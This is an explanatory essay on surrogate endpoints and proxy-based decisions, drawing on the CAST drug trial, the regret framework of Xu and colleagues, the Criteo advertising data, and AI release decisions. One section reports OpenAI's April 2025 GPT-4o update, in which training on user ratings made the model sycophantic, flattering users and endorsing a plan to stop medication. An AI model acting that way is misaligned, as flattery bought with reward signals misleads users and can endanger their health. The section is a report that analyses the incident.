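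That threshold can be impossible to reach. In the hypothetical trial above, a good marker would have to raise survival by more than 67 percentage points. Its effect can be at most 48 points, because it can have made the difference only for the 27% of control patients who had a good marker and lived and the 21% who had a poor one and died. A more precise estimate of the effect wouldn't help. Failing the test means only that the data would look the same if the paradox were present. Yin and colleagues prove that no other test can get more from the same data, so a researcher who wants a firmer answer has to add assumptions or collect outcomes.

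Statisticians are still working on the surrogate paradox. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes two recent studies by Hsiao and colleagues. One develops sufficient conditions that researchers can assess with data. The other examines how the risk of the paradox changes when a new study departs from the assumptions linking it to an old one. The second seems more useful to a decision-maker, who usually knows that the new case differs from the old ones but not by how much.

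### Harm that averages hide

A surrogate that gives the right direction on average can still be wrong for many people, which Ma and colleagues call the individual surrogate paradox. In the strictest case, the treatment makes nobody's surrogate worse, and a better surrogate makes nobody's outcome worse, yet the treatment harms some people. Their example is warfarin, which prevents strokes in people with a common heart rhythm disorder. Preventing a stroke is good for anyone, but warfarin also causes major bleeding in some patients, and a few may die who would otherwise have lived.

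Prentice's central condition can hold even when a treatment harms many people. It holds in a population that Ma and colleagues construct, where the treatment helps 26.5% of people and harms 23.5%, a net gain of three percentage points. At each surrogate value, treated and untreated patients can have the same average outcome if the treatment helps as many people as it harms.

Because each patient is in only one arm, a trial can only put limits on the share harmed. Ma and colleagues derive the tightest limits that the data allow. By their formula, a drug that lowers deaths from 24% to 18%, apparently entirely by improving the marker, could kill anywhere from zero to 18% of patients, even if it worsens nobody's marker. At the upper limit, every patient who died in the treated arm would have lived without the drug, and every patient who died in the control arm would have lived with it. That is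 hardly plausible for a real drug, but ruling it out requires biological knowledge beyond the trial results.

Ma and colleagues found that only one of the criteria they examined rules out the individual paradox without further assumptions. It requires that the surrogate have only two values and that the treatment affect the outcome only through the surrogate.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

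The best-known real case comes from cardiology. Many people who survive a heart attack have ventricular premature beats, extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Earlier studies had found that patients with more of these beats were more likely to die, regardless of how strongly their hearts pumped (Maloney, 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*). It therefore seemed reasonable to expect drugs that suppressed the beats to save lives.

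The FDA had already approved two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, for life-threatening rhythm disorders, and for less severe disorders that caused symptoms when a doctor judged the benefit worth the risk. Doctors also prescribed them to suppress harmless extra beats. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other by April 1989.

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored a trial to test whether suppression reduced deaths. Enrolment began in June 1987 at 27 centres, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. The centres planned to randomise 4,400 patients to encainide, flecainide, moricizine or a placebo. The patients had survived a heart attack, had at least six premature beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none.

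Before randomisation, each patient tried the drugs to see whether one suppressed the beats on a portable heart monitor. *Preliminary report* (1989), which gives the trial's first results, reports that 2,309 patients had entered this phase by March 30, 1989. A drug suppressed the beats in 1,727 of them (75%), and the investigators randomly assigned only these patients to an active drug or a placebo. This design gave the theory its best chance, because everyone in the active arms received a drug that had already improved the proxy in that patient.

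The results for encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months, were as follows.

| Event | Active drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |
| Death from arrhythmia, or cardiac arrest that the patient survived | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |

The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989. In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

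Moricizine had shown no clear harm, so the trial went on with that drug alone. The investigators enrolled patients at higher risk, with weaker hearts and more recent heart attacks, and allowed a higher dose. They stopped this part early as well, in August 1991. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) says they did so because too many patients on moricizine had died of heart problems in their first two weeks on the drug, and because there was little chance of showing a long-term benefit.

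The reason the drugs killed people remains uncertain. Maloney points out that a drug for arrhythmia can cause one, turning harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm, or can make the heart more vulnerable when its blood supply fails. But more patients on the drugs also died of other heart problems (17 on encainide or flecainide, against five on placebo), and nonfatal dangerous rhythms were no more common on the drugs.

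The trial clearly fits the looser version of the paradox, because fewer beats went with better survival, yet the drugs suppressed the beats and increased deaths. Even within the trial, patients whose beats were easy to suppress had a 41% lower rate of arrhythmic death than those whose beats were hard to suppress. Responding to a drug may just be a sign of a healthier heart, but a doctor could easily have taken the difference as evidence that suppression works.

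We don't know whether this case fits the strict definition, because nobody has shown that suppressing the beats would help if a drug did nothing else. If the beats are only a sign of heart damage, suppressing them doesn't help, and a direct toxic effect is enough to explain the deaths. The example by Chen and colleagues, in which the drug fails to suppress the beats in the patients who most need it, doesn't describe this trial well, because every randomised patient had responded, at least at first.

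Ma and colleagues repeat a claim that flecainide, sold as Tambocor, killed more than 50,000 people. If all 200,000 people who used the two drugs in 1989 had faced the trial's added risk, about 9,000 more of them would have died over ten months. Many took the drugs for other conditions, for which the risk may have differed. Flecainide alone could have killed 50,000 only if use had stayed at that level for years and the added risk had remained similar to the trial's throughout, which the trial can't establish.

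The proxy could also have led doctors to reject a useful drug. Maloney notes that beta blockers had improved survival after heart attacks, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing premature beats. Doctors who ranked drugs by how well they suppressed those beats could have chosen encainide over a beta blocker.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened with a chatbot at OpenAI. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it sought users' approval at the expense of good answers. According to OpenAI's unusually detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

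The sycophancy came from training. OpenAI adjusts its models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

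OpenAI then put the updated model through its usual review. Its offline evaluations, fixed sets of tests that it treats as "a proxy for how useful our model is", generally looked good, including those on behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the model and appeared to like it. In such tests it looks at ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

Expert testers at OpenAI talk with each new model before launch, and some of them reported that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about changes in its tone and style, and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

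OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good scores. It released the update, citing positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI monitored early use for two days. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

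The update resembles a surrogate paradox because it pleased users in the test and was bad for them in use, but OpenAI's account doesn't establish that it meets every part of the definition.

The evidence that the update improved the proxy is fairly good, although OpenAI published no figures. The company did not say how many users took part in the A/B test, how much better the new model did than the old one, or whether the offline scores rose or only stayed acceptable.

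The link between the proxy and the outcome is plausible but unmeasured. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which suggests that ratings are informative about individual answers, but it does not report whether people who rate their conversations highly are better off afterwards. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

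The largest gap is in the evidence about the outcome. OpenAI names mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as concerns, but gives no count of people harmed. The public evidence consists of individual reports. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025), one user told the chatbot about a plan to stop taking medication, and it replied "I am so proud of you". Such a reply could do serious harm, but the report doesn't show whether it did, or how often the previous version would have replied the same way. The update was fully in use for only a few days, and any benefit from its other changes would also count towards the outcome. The arrhythmia trial had a placebo arm and counted deaths. OpenAI's A/B test also had a comparison group, but OpenAI has not published any follow-up of how those users fared.

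The case does clearly show how a proxy can lose its value when a developer trains on it. Before the update, users often gave a thumbs-up because an answer was helpful, so ratings carried some information about helpfulness. Once ratings became a reward signal, training favoured whatever earned a thumbs-up, including flattery. This resembles the hospital that took away walking frames. OpenAI then used ratings again in the A/B test, where a model trained to please users would probably do well whether or not it helped them.

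The testers' unease was also a proxy, and in this case a better one. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems "based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and, in some cases, an opt-in trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback. Giving more weight to testers' impressions would have prevented this release. Its effect on decisions overall depends on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well, which OpenAI has not published.

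## Why can a strongly correlated proxy choose badly under a budget?

In the heart trial and the GPT-4o update, the decision-maker made one choice for everybody, but other decisions are about who should receive something scarce. Suppose a hospital has 100 places on a rehabilitation programme and 1,000 patients who could use one. It wants to choose the patients whose chance of living independently in five years would rise most, but it can't wait five years to find out who they are. It could instead choose the patients whose walking speed the programme should improve most within a month. Even if the programme helps every patient on both measures, the hospital may give the places to the wrong people.

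Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) study this kind of decision in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*. An individualized treatment rule uses what is known about a person beforehand to decide whether to treat them. They measure how much of the outcome a decision-maker loses by learning the rule from a proxy. The loss depends on the treatment budget, λ, the largest share of people the decision-maker can treat, which is 10% in the hospital example. The treatment budget is separate from the testing budget, which limits how much evidence the decision-maker can collect.

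### Three counterexamples

Xu and colleagues begin with three small mathematical models in which the proxy leads to bad choices despite having a property that seems to make it safe. A random half of the people receive the treatment (A = 1) and the rest do not (A = 0). Half of the people have some characteristic (X = 1) and the rest lack it (X = 0). Higher values of the proxy S and the outcome Y are better, and both include random noise with a variance of one.

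The first model concerns the ordinary correlation between proxy and outcome:

S = A + αX + noise

Y = −A + αX + noise

Treatment raises everyone's proxy by one point and lowers everyone's outcome by one point. The characteristic, which might be general fitness, raises both by α points. The covariance of S and Y is (α² − 1)/4, and each has a variance of (α² + 5)/4, so their correlation is

(α² − 1) / (α² + 5)

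With α = 10, the correlation is 99/105, or about 0.94. A decision-maker who trusted the proxy would treat everyone and make them all one point worse off. If fitness made no difference (α = 0), the correlation would be −0.2 and the treatment would do the same harm. The correlation mostly reflects how much fit people differ from unfit ones, which has no bearing on whether to treat them.

Part of that correlation comes from mixing treated and untreated people, so one might hope to do better by holding treatment fixed. The second model does this with potential outcomes. A person's potential outcomes are the values they would have with the treatment and without it, like the pairs of marker values used to define principal surrogates. Write Y(1) for the outcome with treatment and Y(0) for the outcome without it, and likewise S(1) and S(0) for the proxy. In the second model:

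| | With treatment | Without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | S(1) = βX + noise | S(0) = α + βX + noise |
| Outcome | Y(1) = βX + noise | Y(0) = −α + βX + noise |

The correlation between proxy and outcome is β²/(β² + 4) whether everybody or nobody receives the treatment. With β = 10, it is about 0.96. But the treatment lowers everyone's proxy by α and raises everyone's outcome by α, so a decision-maker who follows the proxy treats nobody, even though the treatment would help everyone.

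Adding the same amount to everyone's score doesn't change a correlation, so neither correlation depends on α, which is the whole effect of the treatment. Each correlation compares different people under the same treatment, but the decision depends on how much the treatment would change each person's score.

The third model assumes sign preservation, a property Xu and colleagues take from *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020). This means that for every kind of person, the treatment's average effects on the proxy and on the outcome have the same sign. The property is much stricter than being a consistent surrogate, which only has to give the right direction on average. Without a budget limit, sign preservation is enough, because choosing by the proxy and choosing by the outcome lead to treating exactly the same people.

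In this model the effect on the proxy is α + βX and the effect on the outcome is α − βX. If α = 2 and β = 1, people with X = 0 gain two points on both measures, while people with X = 1 gain three points on the proxy but only one on the outcome. Everyone benefits, so everyone should be treated if supplies are unlimited. If there is only enough for half the population, the outcome-optimal rule treats people with X = 0, but the proxy-based rule treats people with X = 1, which is worse than choosing at random.

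Something like this could easily happen in medicine. Patients with the most advanced disease may have the most abnormal markers, which gives a drug the most room to improve those markers, but the damage already done may limit how much longer these patients can live.

### Regret, gain and efficiency

To measure the loss, Xu and colleagues compare the two rules by their effect on the outcome. Their definition of surrogate regret under a budget is

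R(λ) = E{τ_Y(X) [π_Y,λ(X) − π_S,λ(X)]}

The symbols have the following meanings:

- X is everything the decision-maker knows about a person before treatment. It may be a long list of characteristics.
- τ_Y(X) is the average effect of treatment on the outcome among people with those characteristics. τ_S(X) is the same for the proxy.
- π_Y,λ(X) is the outcome-optimal rule. It equals 1 (treat) if τ_Y(X) is positive and among the top share λ of the population, and 0 otherwise.
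- π_S,λ(X) is the proxy-based rule, which does the same with τ_S(X).
- E means the average over the whole population, including people whom neither rule treats.

For each person, the square bracket is 0 if the two rules agree. It is 1 if only the outcome-optimal rule would treat them, so their expected benefit counts as a loss. It is −1 if only the proxy-based rule would treat them, so their expected benefit is subtracted from the loss or, if the treatment is expected to hurt them, the harm is added.

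Without a budget (λ = 1), the formula adds up the size of the treatment's effect on the outcome for everyone about whom the proxy and outcome disagree on whether to treat. The regret is then zero only if they never disagree about anyone for whom treatment makes a difference. In the first counterexample, they disagree about every person and each effect has a size of one point, so the regret is 1.

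A small regret can mean that the proxy is good or that little was at stake. Xu and colleagues therefore add two more measures. Surrogate gain compares the proxy-based rule with treating no one:

G(λ) = E{τ_Y(X) π_S,λ(X)}

Surrogate efficiency compares it with giving the treatment to a random share λ of people:

V(λ) = E{τ_Y(X) [π_S,λ(X) − λ]}

Efficiency can mislead when a treatment harms people on average. Choosing people at random then does harm in proportion to λ, so even a rule that treats nobody has positive efficiency, although its gain is zero.

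The outcome-optimal rule uses only the characteristics in X, so regret leaves out what the decision-maker could have gained by learning more about each person. A hospital that records only age might find that a proxy has almost no regret simply because nobody can choose well by age. The definitions also assume that the decision-maker takes the proxy at face value. Someone who knew that the proxy in the first counterexample pointed the wrong way would reverse it and lose nothing.

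### The third counterexample worked through

The third counterexample is easier to follow across different budgets if X is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The treatment raises the proxy by 2 + X and the outcome by 2 − X, so everyone gains between two and three points on the proxy and between one and two on the outcome.

The outcome-optimal rule treats the people with the lowest X, from 0 up to λ. Averaged over the whole population, their benefit is the area under 2 − X over that range:

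2λ − λ²/2

The proxy-based rule treats the people with the highest X, from 1 − λ up to 1. Their benefit is the area under the same line over the other end:

λ + λ²/2

The regret is the difference:

R(λ) = (2λ − λ²/2) − (λ + λ²/2) = λ − λ² = λ(1 − λ)

People gain 1.5 points on average, so treating a random share λ yields a benefit of 1.5λ. Subtracting this from the benefit of the proxy-based rule gives an efficiency of −λ(1 − λ)/2. The proxy therefore does worse than random selection at every budget too small to treat everyone.

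| Share treated (λ) | Benefit of best rule | Benefit of proxy rule (gain) | Benefit of random choice | Regret | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.195 | 0.105 | 0.150 | 0.090 | −0.045 |
| 25% | 0.469 | 0.281 | 0.375 | 0.188 | −0.094 |
| 50% | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.750 | 0.250 | −0.125 |
| 75% | 1.219 | 1.031 | 1.125 | 0.188 | −0.094 |
| 100% | 1.500 | 1.500 | 1.500 | 0 | 0 |

When the budget covers half the cases, using the proxy is much better than treating nobody (a gain of 0.625) but worse than choosing at random (an efficiency of −0.125). A decision-maker who looked only at the gain would probably be satisfied with the proxy.

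Regret is largest when the budget covers half the people, but as a share of the benefit the best rule achieves, it is largest when the budget is smallest. Choosing by the proxy loses 46% of that benefit at a budget of 10%, 29% at 50%, and 15% at 75%. When the decision-maker can treat almost everyone, even a reversed ranking leaves out only a few people.

This proxy can also be very highly correlated with the outcome. With the same noise as in the earlier models and half the population treated, the correlation is about 0.44. If half the people also have some other advantage, unrelated to X, that adds ten points to both proxy and outcome whether or not they are treated, the correlation rises to about 0.96, but every figure in the table stays the same. Choosing whom to treat by this proxy still does worse than a lottery, even though the proxy gives the correct direction of the effect for every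 person.

### A proxy that passes Prentice's test

The older clinical criteria exclude some of these proxies. Prentice's central condition is meant to rule out cases where the treatment affects the outcome without going through the proxy, as it does in all three counterexamples. But that condition can hold even when a treatment harms many people, as in the population that Ma and colleagues constructed. Another example by Xu and colleagues shows that a proxy-based rule may then treat exactly the people whom the treatment harms. It has three equally large groups, and the table gives each group's values with and without treatment.

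| Group | Proxy, untreated | Proxy, treated | Outcome, untreated | Outcome, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the untreated arm of a trial in this population, the people with a proxy value of 2 come from groups A and C. Half of them have an outcome of 4 and half have an outcome of 0. Everyone with a proxy value of 3 has an outcome of 3. In the treated arm, the people with a proxy value of 2 come from groups B and C instead, but their outcomes are split the same way, and everyone with a value of 3 again has an outcome of 3. Among people with the same proxy value, outcomes are distributed identically in both arms, so Prentice's central condition holds exactly. Each proxy value also equals the average outcome of the people who have it, and the treatment's average effect is zero on both the proxy and the outcome.

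The proxy-based rule treats group A, the only group that the treatment harms. The average outcome is 2, compared with 7/3 if nobody is treated and 8/3 if group B is. With a budget of at least a third, the regret is 2/3 and both gain and efficiency are −1/3.

Xu and colleagues use this example against a method that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020. The method first transforms the proxy so that it predicts the outcome as closely as possible. Here the best transformation leaves the proxy unchanged, because no function of the proxy predicts the outcome better than the proxy itself. Like Prentice's condition, Wang's method concerns the treatment's effect on a whole population, where errors about different groups can cancel.

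### Estimating regret from data

Nobody knows the true effects τ_Y(X) and τ_S(X), so researchers have to estimate them, and then estimate the regret of rules built on those estimates. The method needs two data sets, one recording treatment, characteristics and outcome, and the other recording treatment, characteristics and proxy. The data sets don't have to share any people, which helps when the outcome comes from a small, slow study and the proxy from a large, quick one.

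Both data sets have to meet two conditions. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, it must be as good as random who received the treatment, and every kind of person must have had some chance of receiving it and some chance of not receiving it. A randomised trial meets both by design. The estimator then works as follows:

1. Split the outcome data at random into two halves, one for building the rules and one for judging them.
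2. In the building half, fit one model that predicts the outcome with treatment and another that predicts it without. The difference between their predictions estimates τ_Y(X).
3. Do the same for the proxy in the second data set to estimate τ_S(X), and estimate each person's chance of having received the treatment.
4. Find the cut-offs that only a share λ of people exceed on each estimated effect, and use them to write down the two rules.
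5. In the judging half, find the people about whom the rules disagree, estimate how much each would benefit from treatment, and add or subtract that benefit as in the definition of regret. Divide the total by the number of people in the half.

The split in the first step matters because a rule looks better than it is when researchers judge it on the same people they used to build it. Splitting also wastes data, so Xu and colleagues describe a version in which the researcher rotates which parts of the data are used to build the rule and which to judge it, then averages the results.

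Step 5 corrects for errors in the outcome predictions. Suppose the models predict that a person would score 10 with treatment and 7 without, an effect of 3. The person had a 50% chance of treatment, received it and scored 11, one point above the prediction. The estimator divides this error by the 50% chance, because each treated person also represents a similar person who went untreated, and adds the result to the predicted effect, giving 5. If the person had gone untreated and scored 8, the prediction without treatment would have been one point too low, and the estimator would have subtracted two points from the predicted effect, giving 1. The corrected values are very noisy for any one person, but systematic errors in the predictions tend to cancel when the researcher averages over many people.

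Statisticians call this kind of estimator doubly robust. Its remaining error is roughly the product of the errors in the outcome predictions and in the estimated chances of treatment, so it disappears if either set of estimates is right. In a randomised trial the researcher knows the chances of treatment exactly, so poor outcome predictions make the estimated benefit of a given rule less precise but don't bias it.

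The correction does not help with mistakes in the rules themselves, which happen most often near the cut-offs. Someone whose true effect on the proxy is just above the cut-off can easily have an estimated effect just below it, and the estimated rule then treats the wrong person. Such mistakes do little harm under the outcome-optimal rule without a budget, because its cut-off is zero and people near it have almost nothing to gain or lose. They can do more harm under the proxy-based rule, because treatment that barely changes a person's proxy may greatly change their outcome. With a budget, the researcher also has to estimate the cut-offs.

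Xu and colleagues deal with this by assuming that few people are near the cut-offs. Specifically, the share of people within a distance t of a cut-off must shrink at least as fast as some power of t. Any positive power makes the estimate converge on the true regret as the data grow, provided the fitted models converge too. Their guarantee for confidence intervals needs a stronger assumption, which under a budget is a power above one. The worked example above doesn't meet that requirement because its effects are evenly spread, so the share of people within t of a cut-off is 2t, a power of exactly one. The intervals may still be accurate in such cases, since the assumption is sufficient but not necessary.

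The first data set also has to contain outcomes for both treated and untreated people. Decision-makers therefore have to calculate a proxy's regret on past decisions and hope it will be similar for later ones. They can't calculate it for a new treatment that has no outcomes yet.

### Precision in simulations

Xu and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated data for which they knew the truth. The proxy and the outcome each took the value 0 or 1, with probabilities that depended on two characteristics. They tried sample sizes from 500 to 3,000 and budgets from 10% to 40%, and repeated each simulation 10,000 times.

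The estimates were nearly unbiased, with an average error of at most 0.003 on every measure. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value between 93.7% and 95.1% of the time. These results are reassuring about the cut-offs, since ordinary numbers of people are near them and the simulated effects vary smoothly.

The estimates were also imprecise. Without a budget, the standard deviation of the estimated regret was 0.055 with a sample of 500 and 0.021 with a sample of 3,000, while the probabilities that Xu and colleagues chose imply a true regret of about 0.01. Even with the largest simulated sample, researchers usually couldn't distinguish this proxy from a perfect one. The standard deviation falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to a quarter of the true regret would take well over 100,000 people. Studies that large are common in online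 advertising but very rare in medicine.

### The Criteo advertising study

For an application to real data, Xu and colleagues used records that the advertising company Criteo published for research. The records cover 25,309,483 users from several experiments in which Criteo withheld advertisements from a random part of the audience. The treatment is being assigned to receive advertising, and the outcome is whether the user bought something, which 0.23% did. The two candidate proxies are whether the user visited the advertiser's site, which 4.13% did, and whether the user was actually exposed to the advertisement.

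Xu and colleagues imagined an advertiser that could reach only 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of users. They estimated the effects with four machine-learning methods that each combine many decision trees. Regret ranged from 0.000049 to 0.000195, which they describe as small.

Those numbers are hard to judge alone because so few people buy anything. Regret and gain add up to the benefit of the outcome-optimal rule, so regret divided by their sum is the share of the available benefit that the proxy loses. The table shows the estimates as purchases per million users, with the range over the four methods.

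| Proxy | Budget | Regret | Gain | Share of benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | 5% | 139–195 | 301–497 | 24–32% |
| Visit | 10% | 83–116 | 374–632 | 14–22% |
| Visit | 15% | 63–105 | 408–700 | 8–20% |
| Visit | 20% | 53–94 | 470–730 | 7–15% |
| Exposure | 5% | 102–133 | 306–531 | 17–30% |
| Exposure | 10% | 79–129 | 364–608 | 12–25% |
| Exposure | 15% | 49–109 | 399–675 | 8–21% |
| Exposure | 20% | 54–71 | 452–716 | 7–14% |

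An advertiser that could treat only 5% of users and chose them by either proxy would lose between a sixth and a third of the extra purchases it could have had. At 20%, the loss is much smaller. This fits the worked example, where a proxy that ranks people badly loses the largest share of the possible benefit when the fewest people can be treated.

Unlike the proxy in that example, both of these are far better than chance. With the random forest method, choosing the 5% of users with the highest predicted effect on visits brings 421 extra purchases per million users, compared with about 44 when 5% are chosen at random. Efficiency was clearly positive in every combination of proxy, budget and method. An advertiser without purchase data would therefore do well to use visits or exposure, even though either misses much of the possible benefit. It is unclear from the estimates which of the two is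 better, because exposure does better at every budget with random forest, but visits often do better with other methods.

The regret figures may also be too low. Each one compares the proxy-based rule with the best rule the same method could learn from purchases, which are rare enough to make learning difficult. At a 5% budget, the purchase-based rule produced about 660 extra purchases per million with LightGBM but only about 440 with XGBoost. LightGBM's visit-based rule produced 497, more than XGBoost's purchase-based rule, so in this study the choice of method could matter more than the choice between proxy and outcome. The best possible rule for purchases must be at least as good as any learned rule, so the loss from using a proxy with XGBoost is larger than XGBoost's regret figure.

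The number of users and the visit and purchase rates that Xu and colleagues report match the first version of Criteo's data, which Criteo later replaced because of a flaw. Criteo AI Lab's *Criteo Uplift Prediction Dataset* (2018), the page that describes the records, explains that the effect of advertising varied between advertisers, and that a model could infer the advertiser from a user's characteristics. This made it artificially easy to predict whom an advertisement would influence. The corrected version has 13,979,592 users.

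The correction changed the average effects substantially. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (2021) gives the original estimates, in which advertising raised visits by 68.7% and purchases by 37.2%. In the corrected data, the increases are 27.0% and 59.4%. The flaw probably made the gain and efficiency look better than they were. Its effect on regret is harder to guess, since it could have helped both the proxy-based and purchase-based rules. Criteo had also sampled users unevenly to conceal how well its advertising works, so neither version represents a real audience. The study demonstrates the method well, but an advertiser shouldn't rely on its percentages.

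### Building a better proxy

Regret measures how good an existing proxy is. Economists have worked more on constructing good ones. Their best-known method, the surrogate index, combines several short-term measurements into a prediction of the long-term outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) tested it on a job training experiment in California. Employment rates over the first six quarters were enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the full nine years of data.

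To build the index, researchers use data that include both short-term and long-term results, and predict the long-term outcome from the short-term measurements and people's characteristics. They then calculate this prediction for everyone in a new experiment and compare the predictions for the treated and untreated groups. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this method. Among people with the same characteristics, treatment in the experiment must be as good as random, and Prentice's central condition must hold for the short-term measurements. The relation between short-term and long-term results must also be the same in both datasets.

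Including characteristics in the index can greatly change who receives treatment. In the example with groups A, B and C, a proxy value of 3 is associated with a better outcome in the population as a whole but a worse one within group A, where the outcome is 3 instead of 4. An index that includes group membership would predict a loss from treating group A and a gain from treating group B, so it would have no regret. Including characteristics doesn't guarantee this in the first three counterexamples, because the treatment there has a direct effect on the outcome.

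Companies often use a simpler version of the surrogate index. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which draws on interviews with industry practitioners, reports that some companies apply the term to any short-term effect they use as an estimate of the long-term one, such as the first week's effect multiplied by a conversion factor. The factor may correct the size of the estimate, but it can't improve a decision about whom to treat, because multiplying everyone's effect by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking.

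*Targeting for long-term outcomes* compares a surrogate index with early revenue on real customers, with revenue over 18 months as the outcome. After the first month, the surrogate index gave estimates of the average effect that were indistinguishable from those based on the 18-month revenue itself. Early revenue is part of the 18-month total, so the two are bound to be correlated, but a targeting policy that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing policy.

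An index can also agree with the outcome most of the time and still miss many good decisions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, examined 200 experiments at Netflix with 1,098 test arms. Conclusions from an index based on 14 days of data were about 95% consistent with those from effects measured directly at day 63. But among the changes that Netflix would have launched on the 63-day results, the index identified only 79% on one count and 65% on another. Overall agreement was probably high because most changes have no clear effect, and it is easy to agree on those. Calculating the regret would also require the size of the missed benefits, which could be small if the index mainly missed marginal improvements.

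Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) say in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* that drug regulators are unlikely to accept a surrogate index as a trial's endpoint, because it depends partly on patients' characteristics before treatment. The treatment can't change those characteristics, and researchers could manipulate the result by choosing participants who have particular ones. Margueritte and colleagues instead propose a composite endpoint, a formula that uses only measurements taken after treatment and that researchers fix before the trial begins.

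Their method chooses the formula whose treatment effect is closest to the effect on the outcome for each kind of patient, by minimising the average squared difference. Matching only the average effect over all patients would be too easy, because researchers could rescale almost any measurement that the treatment changes until the averages agreed. In the example with groups A, B and C, the method would reverse the sign of the proxy, so that the effect on the proxy matches the effect on the outcome in every group. An ordinary regression of outcome on proxy would keep the original sign and lead the decision-maker to treat group A. In simulations and on data from a real experiment, Margueritte and colleagues found that the best version of their method predicted the effect on the outcome better than established methods. The method still requires a form of Prentice's condition, so a direct effect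 of treatment on the outcome can make it fail too.

Matching effects in this way also limits regret. If the root-mean-square difference between the effect on the composite and the effect on the outcome is at most half a point, regret can't exceed half a point at any budget. But a proxy can have no regret without matching effects. If it exaggerated every effect tenfold, the squared differences would be very large, but it would still rank everyone correctly.

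## How does surrogate regret apply to releasing an AI model?

Defining regret requires a set of cases, an action that someone takes in only some of them, and an outcome that the action changes. A release decision has all three, so most of the framework carries over from medicine and advertising. Some parts fit badly, and the definition doesn't account for measuring the proxy with a limited number of tests, which is a major problem for AI developers.

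### Matching the parts

| Part of the framework | In medicine | In a release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Case | A patient | A candidate model in a given use |
| Action | Giving the drug | Releasing the model |
| Alternative | Not giving it | Holding the model back |
| What the decision-maker knows beforehand, X | Age, medical history | How the developer trained the model, what it can do, who will use it |
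| Effect on the outcome, τ_Y(X) | Expected gain in survival | Expected net benefit of releasing, compared with holding |
| Proxy | A blood test | Benchmark scores, red-teaming results, user ratings |
| Proxy-based rule | Treat if the marker should improve | Release if the model passes |

Each case has to include how the model will be used, because a model that is safe for one purpose may be dangerous for another. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, calls for a new review when the conditions of use change significantly, for example when customers become able to retrain an existing model or when the company publishes the model's weights.

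Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes close to judging releases by their outcome, benefits included. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months explaining whether the risks it identifies "are justified by corresponding benefits". Under OpenAI's policy, the test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The factors it lists for that judgment do not include the benefits of release. A company may have good reasons for such a rule, but calculating the rule's regret requires counting those benefits.

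The proxy fits the framework of Xu and colleagues less well, because in that framework the treatment changes the proxy. A red-teaming result already exists when the developer decides whether to release the model, so release can't change it. Strictly speaking, the result belongs in X, with the other things the developer knows beforehand. Regret is still well defined, because it requires only two rules and the effect of release on the outcome. A small user trial is closer to a clinical surrogate, because the difference in ratings between the new model and the old one is a treatment effect.

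A developer deciding on a release also has more than two options. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI released three models together, Sol, Terra and Luna, with safeguards adapted to each model's capabilities, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). With several options, regret is the expected outcome of the best one minus that of the one chosen.

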